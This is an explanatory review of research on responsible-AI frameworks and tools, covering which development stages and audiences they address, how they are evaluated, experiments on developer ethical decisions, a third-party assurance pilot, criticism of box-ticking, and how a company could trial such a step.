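| Deciding whether to build the system | 17.1% |
| Turning the need into a technical problem | 32.9% |
| Collecting data | 50.0% |
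| Processing data | 53.7% |
| Modelling | 59.8% |
| Testing that the system works | 47.6% |
| Checking it against the thresholds for release | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 26.8% |

Of the validated tools, 78.0% (64 tools) address developers, a category that includes data scientists and engineers, and 53.7% address designers, who include product managers and domain experts. Only 18.3% address leaders, 11.0% address end users, and 9.8% (eight tools) address affected communities, which are those a system may harm.

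No validated tool helps end users take part in deciding whether to build a system, and only one, the Community Jury that Microsoft recommends for its fairness goal, helps affected communities do so. There are few tools for communities, and many of them concern monitoring. For example, one lets people find out whether a company has already trained a model on their writing.

Only two validated tools cover all nine stages: an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office, written for auditors, and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist. A team that wants tested guidance for a whole project therefore has to combine several tools, and the combination may be untested.

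These results seem to conflict with the CSET matrix, in which frameworks for governance teams outnumbered those for development teams by two to one. The difference probably comes from what each study included. Narayanan and Schoeberl excluded software, whereas Kuehnert and colleagues included it and left out high-level guidance, which is often written for managers.

Some of the classifications also look doubtful. Kuehnert and colleagues describe PyRIT, the attack software from Microsoft's red team, as a way to track AI practices, and they include an earlier review of other people's tools among their examples of validated tools. A few such errors would not change the broad pattern, because the gap between 64 tools and eight is so large.

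Kuehnert and colleagues warn that untested tools can create a "false sense of assurance". Their review can't show how often this happens, because they examined the tools' documents and not the companies that use the tools. The grid shows which stages researchers have written tools for, but these may not be the stages where a tool would prevent the most harm.

### How researchers usually test a tool

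Berman and colleagues looked more closely at a smaller sample of 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. They chose the tools for variety, so their counts don't represent the whole field. Nine publications used workshops, and seven used worked examples, in which the writers demonstrate the tool themselves. Three used the tool developers' own experience with the tool as evidence.

Only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly. One described a classroom trial of a workshop guide, and another described a series of pilot workshops. Most of the other publications examined whether people could use the tool as its designers intended.

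A tool meant to make people stop and think can be easy to use but ineffective. In one of the publications, researchers compared an automated tool with an interactive one and noted that automation saved time but might leave users with less understanding. If the retailer had a language model fill in every field of its impact assessment, users could rate the assessment much higher in a survey even if the team had stopped thinking about applicants.

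Many evaluations also leave out the colleagues who make responsible AI difficult. In one, participants imagined making decisions for a team and reviewed a notebook of analysis supposedly written by a colleague. They could reject a biased model without anyone objecting that this would delay the launch. Other researchers recruited participants only from their own company or relied on computer science students.

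Berman and colleagues worked only from public documents. Companies may have better evidence in private, but a team choosing a framework can't use it. The researchers also acknowledge that the people who build these tools have little money for evaluation, but a small usability study still doesn't show that a tool reduces harm.

### Experiments on what developers decide

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was built on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others learned only that the company had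 strong ethical standards.

All participants then decided what they would do in 11 situations, most based on dilemmas that developers had described online. In one, they could copy data to a personal drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any situation, for students or professionals.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one. If the code had changed professionals' answers to a question by 15 percentage points, a sample this size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of showing a significant result, even before the researchers corrected for testing 11 situations. Some questions also left little room for improvement. On one, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late at the office. The comparison group had also heard about ethical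 standards, which may have made them more careful.

The code is closer to a list of principles than to a process framework, because it doesn't require anyone to test a model or get approval. The result is therefore stronger evidence against giving engineers a statement of values than against giving them a task with a deadline.

In a side result, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written software that cheats a test, whereas 12 of the other 44 would have. Volkswagen had used such software to hide its diesel cars' emissions. McNamara and colleagues suggest that familiar news stories may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. But they didn't randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

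All of these answers described intentions. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that comes closer to measuring what people build. About 400 AI engineers each developed an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives, awareness of bias and technical knowledge of AI ethics, then examined 8.2 million predictions from the finished algorithms.

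Biased training data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it. This supports the steps in which a team checks its data for missing groups and pays to fill the gaps. However, the engineers worked individually and did not follow a complete framework. The researchers also knew how well the people had done in mathematics, so they could measure every error, which the retailer can't do.

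Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied people with no particular interest in responsible AI. Volunteers for such studies tend to be enthusiasts, so a tool that works for them may fail with their colleagues. The researchers built an interactive version of Microsoft's impact assessment that shows users short stories about their own system causing harm. In one story, software that schedules lift repairs gives low priority to an accessible lift because only one employee uses it, and he is trapped inside for hours.

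To write the stories, a language model first lists people the system might affect, including unlikely ones, and drafts a story for each combination of person and type of harm. It then rewrites the drafts to be less predictable and more concrete, and selects the two with the most serious consequences.

In a controlled study with 29 practitioners, those who saw these stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary AI-generated stories. They also added about five times as many new categories of harm. Such large differences from a small change to a form suggest that the wording of a prompt can matter a great deal, and that a disappointing result with one template may not apply to another.

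The study measured attention during a single session, so it doesn't show that anyone later changed a product. Choosing stories for surprise and severity could also lead a team to focus on a dramatic accident and neglect a common, duller problem such as unreadable CVs. The product manager would still have to ask how likely each harm is.

Controlled experiments like these remain rare among the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed.

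### What two systems and six interviews can establish

Kim and Kuehnert, who led the review of 226 tools, have since tried to provide early evidence for their own framework. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which outside reviewers interview people in each role, collect data, code and documents, and grade both how the team worked and the results on a four-level scale.

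The researchers applied the process to two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the framework and asked what they thought of it.

The interviews revealed that managers at the private firm had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. The team had not properly consulted the tool's future users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the public agency, a staff member wanted to know how the housing model affected people but had no way to find out.

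This shows that trained researchers can carry out the interviews in two very different organisations and learn something useful. It is weaker evidence that the framework improves AI systems, because the firm had already withdrawn the document tool and no finding could change it. The researchers had also designed the grading scale partly from interviews about that tool, which made a good fit more likely. They collected no data or test results from either project, so they did not use the part of the framework that grades results.

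There was no comparison either, and a product manager who spent an afternoon with the future users might also have learned that they didn't want the document tool. The experts were mostly positive, but they had not used the framework and were predicting how it would perform. One expert couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They explain that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years, in which organisations act on the findings and researchers check whether the organisations' systems improve. The two trials are a good reason to run a larger one.

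### Box-ticking and its defenders

Critics say that staff complete these forms without thinking, or use them to justify decisions already made. Before designing their stories, Nahar and colleagues saw both problems at one technology organisation. Between April and November 2023, they observed governance meetings, project meetings, and working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist, and interviewed five employees.

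The organisation's governance team provided templates, training and personal coaching. Yet one data scientist filled in the part of a template that helped her trace data sources and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none.

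The researchers observed about 22 hours of meetings, could not record them, and may have missed informal conversations. They studied only one organisation, so their findings can't establish how common the problem is. But many practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed worried about the same problem, and some described companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity. There is therefore good evidence that this can happen, but nobody has measured how often.

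Box-ticking also does more damage to steps that require thought than to fixed tests. A test that blocks any release with an accuracy gap above five points works even if the engineer running it doesn't care about fairness. But a bored employee who is asked to imagine who might be hurt can write "none" in a few seconds.

Defenders of frameworks reply that even a form completed without enthusiasm creates a record. The two projects that Kim and colleagues examined give this reply reasonable support. Staff had changed on both, the housing model had passed through three versions of its team, and one person found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. Notes from the time would have helped. However, a form filled in after the decisions gives a false history of how the team made them. Checking the dates would expose this if the software saved one for every answer.

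Another reply is that a written code gives employees grounds to refuse unethical work, an idea McNamara and colleagues cite from earlier research on business ethics. This is plausible, since an engineer can more easily tell a manager "the release criteria don't allow it" than "I don't like it". But McNamara and colleagues' own experiment found no sign that a code changed what people intended to do, and it didn't test whether employees can stand up to a manager. Volkswagen also sold cars with the cheating software even though engineers there had objected to it.

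The third defence is that forms make omissions visible. Blank fields are easy to spot. For example, anyone who opened the data scientist's template could see that she had skipped the section on fairness. Forms are much less revealing when someone writes a confident "no concerns", which looks the same however long the author spent on the question. Deng and colleagues describe one study in which practitioners said Google's *People + AI Guidebook* had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. This is encouraging, but it relies on people's own accounts. A reviewer could learn more by asking the team which harms it considered and dismissed, because the team would then have to explain an empty list.

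Making the forms mandatory would answer only part of the criticism. Deng and colleagues report that some companies have moved from voluntary guidelines to mandatory checklists, which should increase the number of completed forms. But the data scientists Nahar and colleagues observed did only the minimum when their managers asked.

### A trial that a large company could run

A direct test would assign some product teams to a new step and let the others continue as before. Suppose 40% of teams normally change their data, design or launch date because of a risk they found, and the step would raise this to 60%. A trial would need about 95 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The retailer's one team is too few for such a trial, but Microsoft's nearly 2,500 reviews a year would be more than enough.

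Showing a reduction in serious harm would be much harder. If 2% of products caused such harm and the step halved the rate, the trial would need about 2,300 products in each group, for a total nearly twice the number Microsoft reviews in a year. Researchers would therefore have to rely partly on measures that change sooner, such as error rates for the worst-served group. Berman and colleagues note that the field has not yet agreed on such measures.

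A company might reasonably refuse to withhold a safety step from half its products. It could instead introduce the step in some departments in January and the rest in July, then compare how much the two groups changed before July. This gives weaker evidence than random assignment to separate groups, because the departments may differ and engineers may share the new form with colleagues in departments that haven't started. The company could reduce the effect of differences between departments by drawing lots for which ones start early.

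The evaluators should not know which teams used the new step. They would also need access to the products and test results, because comparing paperwork would favour the group that had to fill in more forms.
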